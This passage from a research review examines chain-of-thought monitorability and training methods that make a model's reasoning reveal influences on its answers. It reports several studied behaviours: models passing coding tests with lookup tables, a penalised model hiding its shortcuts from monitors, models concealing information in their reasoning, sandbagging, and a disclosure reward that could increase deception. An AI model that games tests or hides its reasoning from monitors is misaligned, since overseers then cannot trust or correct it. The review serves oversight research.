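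The effects were smaller on GPT-OSS models that had not had the damaging training. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. For GPT-OSS-20B, given a prompt that nudged it towards one answer, the share rose from 24% to 32%. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases. There is therefore good evidence that this reward repairs damage, but only weak evidence that it improves an undamaged reasoning model well beyond its usual level. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would last through further training on other goals.

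### Gains without a new reward

Jia and colleagues kept the ordinary outcome reward and changed how the model learned from it. In a transformer, the answer can draw on the prompt directly or through the reasoning. Their four methods weaken what the model learns through the direct route. The first blocks the answer's attention to the prompt while computing the update. The second keeps that attention but stops training from strengthening it. The third, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the parameter changes. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update so that the answer can't rely on it too heavily.

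In the arithmetic task with a professor's guess, all four methods made the model mention the guess much more often. Its answers depended more on the number in the reasoning and less on the number in the prompt. With CoT Gradient, the model was also more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In the programming task, three of the four methods made the model's reasoning reveal the lookup tables it used to pass the visible tests. The exception was the method that only stopped training from strengthening the direct attention. None of the four stopped the cheating, but with the other three a monitor could have caught it by reading the reasoning.

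The mathematics run is more useful for judging the plateau because training included no hints. CoT Gradient, the changed update, kept looser mentions of hints at around 90% and explicit acknowledgements steady, while ordinary GRPO made the looser mentions rarer. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. The details of the update can therefore determine which way openness moves when the reward doesn't depend on it. Two of the four methods needed too much compute to try on this 7-billion-parameter model.

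Changing the data can have a similar effect. Xiong and colleagues trained two models for a second stage on instruction-following prompts, which raised their peak monitorability scores by about 0.10 and 0.15, although neither stage rewarded openness. The second stage also doubled the length of the run, which gave more opportunities for a high peak by chance. But if measurements were typically off by 0.04, going from 12 checkpoints to 24 would raise the expected peak by only about 0.01.

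Of the remedies here, this is the easiest to adopt, since it needs no new grader and doesn't reward or penalize the content of the reasoning. Some of its gains may appear only on tests that add something to the prompt, because instruction-following data trains a model to attend to every part of the prompt. It may also reduce capability, as it did when the smaller model trained only on instruction following, so a developer would have to measure both the gains and any loss of capability.

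### When the reward depends on what the reasoning says

The most direct way to make a model disclose an influence is to have a grader read the reasoning and reward the disclosure. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with prompts to which it added evidence, a suggested answer, or a motive to underperform or deceive. One judgement was whether the answer showed the behaviour the addition was meant to produce, and the other, based only on the reasoning, was whether the model openly gave the addition as its reason. The reward was 4 if both were true, −2 if only one was, and 0 if neither was.

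They also found that the usual monitorability score can be too generous. In the earlier example, a hint accounted for at least 71% of the hinted answers. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of those answers. The usual score assumes that as many flags as possible fall on answers the hint caused, which gives a detection rate of 0.60/0.71, or about 85%. If as many as possible fall on answers the model would have given anyway, the rate is only

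(0.60 + 0.71 − 1) / 0.71 ≈ 43%

The true rate could lie anywhere between the two. The table gives scores under each assumption, before and after reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor.

| Model | Generous score before | Generous score after | Strict score before | Strict score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
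| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

The model with the lowest starting scores gained the most, and Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed. Two imitation-based methods also generally raised the scores. Fu and colleagues state that higher scores don't establish that faithfulness improved, and they did not test models that were trying to avoid detection.

The reward has another drawback, which these scores are not designed to detect. When a prompt gives the model a motive to deceive, the model earns 4 if it deceives and openly explains the deception, but 0 if it answers honestly and ignores the motive. Training could therefore make a model deceive more often as well as more openly. A developer using such a reward would have to measure both how often the model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour a monitor catches.

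A penalty creates the opposite incentive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed that increase and might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

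The selection account predicts this. Under an outcome reward, a model that takes a shortcut gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning mentions the shortcut, so openness can plateau. Once a grader penalises the mention, reasoning that omits the shortcut gets more reward, and training reduces openness for as long as that difference lasts.

OpenAI also graded reasoning by accident and found no clear harm. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because the effect should depend on what the grader penalises, how much weight the penalty carries and how often the penalised text appears. OpenAI's tests could also have missed a modest decline in monitorability, because the scores are noisy.

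### What laboratories do

Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also tries to avoid grading reasoning during training. However, DeepSeek-R1's later training included a safety reward that covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded does not fully protect its monitorability. Anwar and colleagues cite research in which models supervised only on their outputs still learned to hide information in their reasoning, and kept doing so on new tasks. They also note that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. They propose adding a separate stage of monitorability training while continuing to leave the reasoning ungraded.

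Tracking openness during training can catch an unintended decline. OpenAI did this in the two large runs that Guan and colleagues followed, and has since released the evaluations, along with the filter that removed the false drop in sandbagging. Other developers can now run the same tests on their own checkpoints.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) used older Claude models to test how far training for good behaviour carries over to new situations. Training a model on cases resembling a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though the training situations were very different from those in the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and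 on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

The same risk applies to rewards for openness, which could raise a model's score on one kind of hint test without making it more open elsewhere. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
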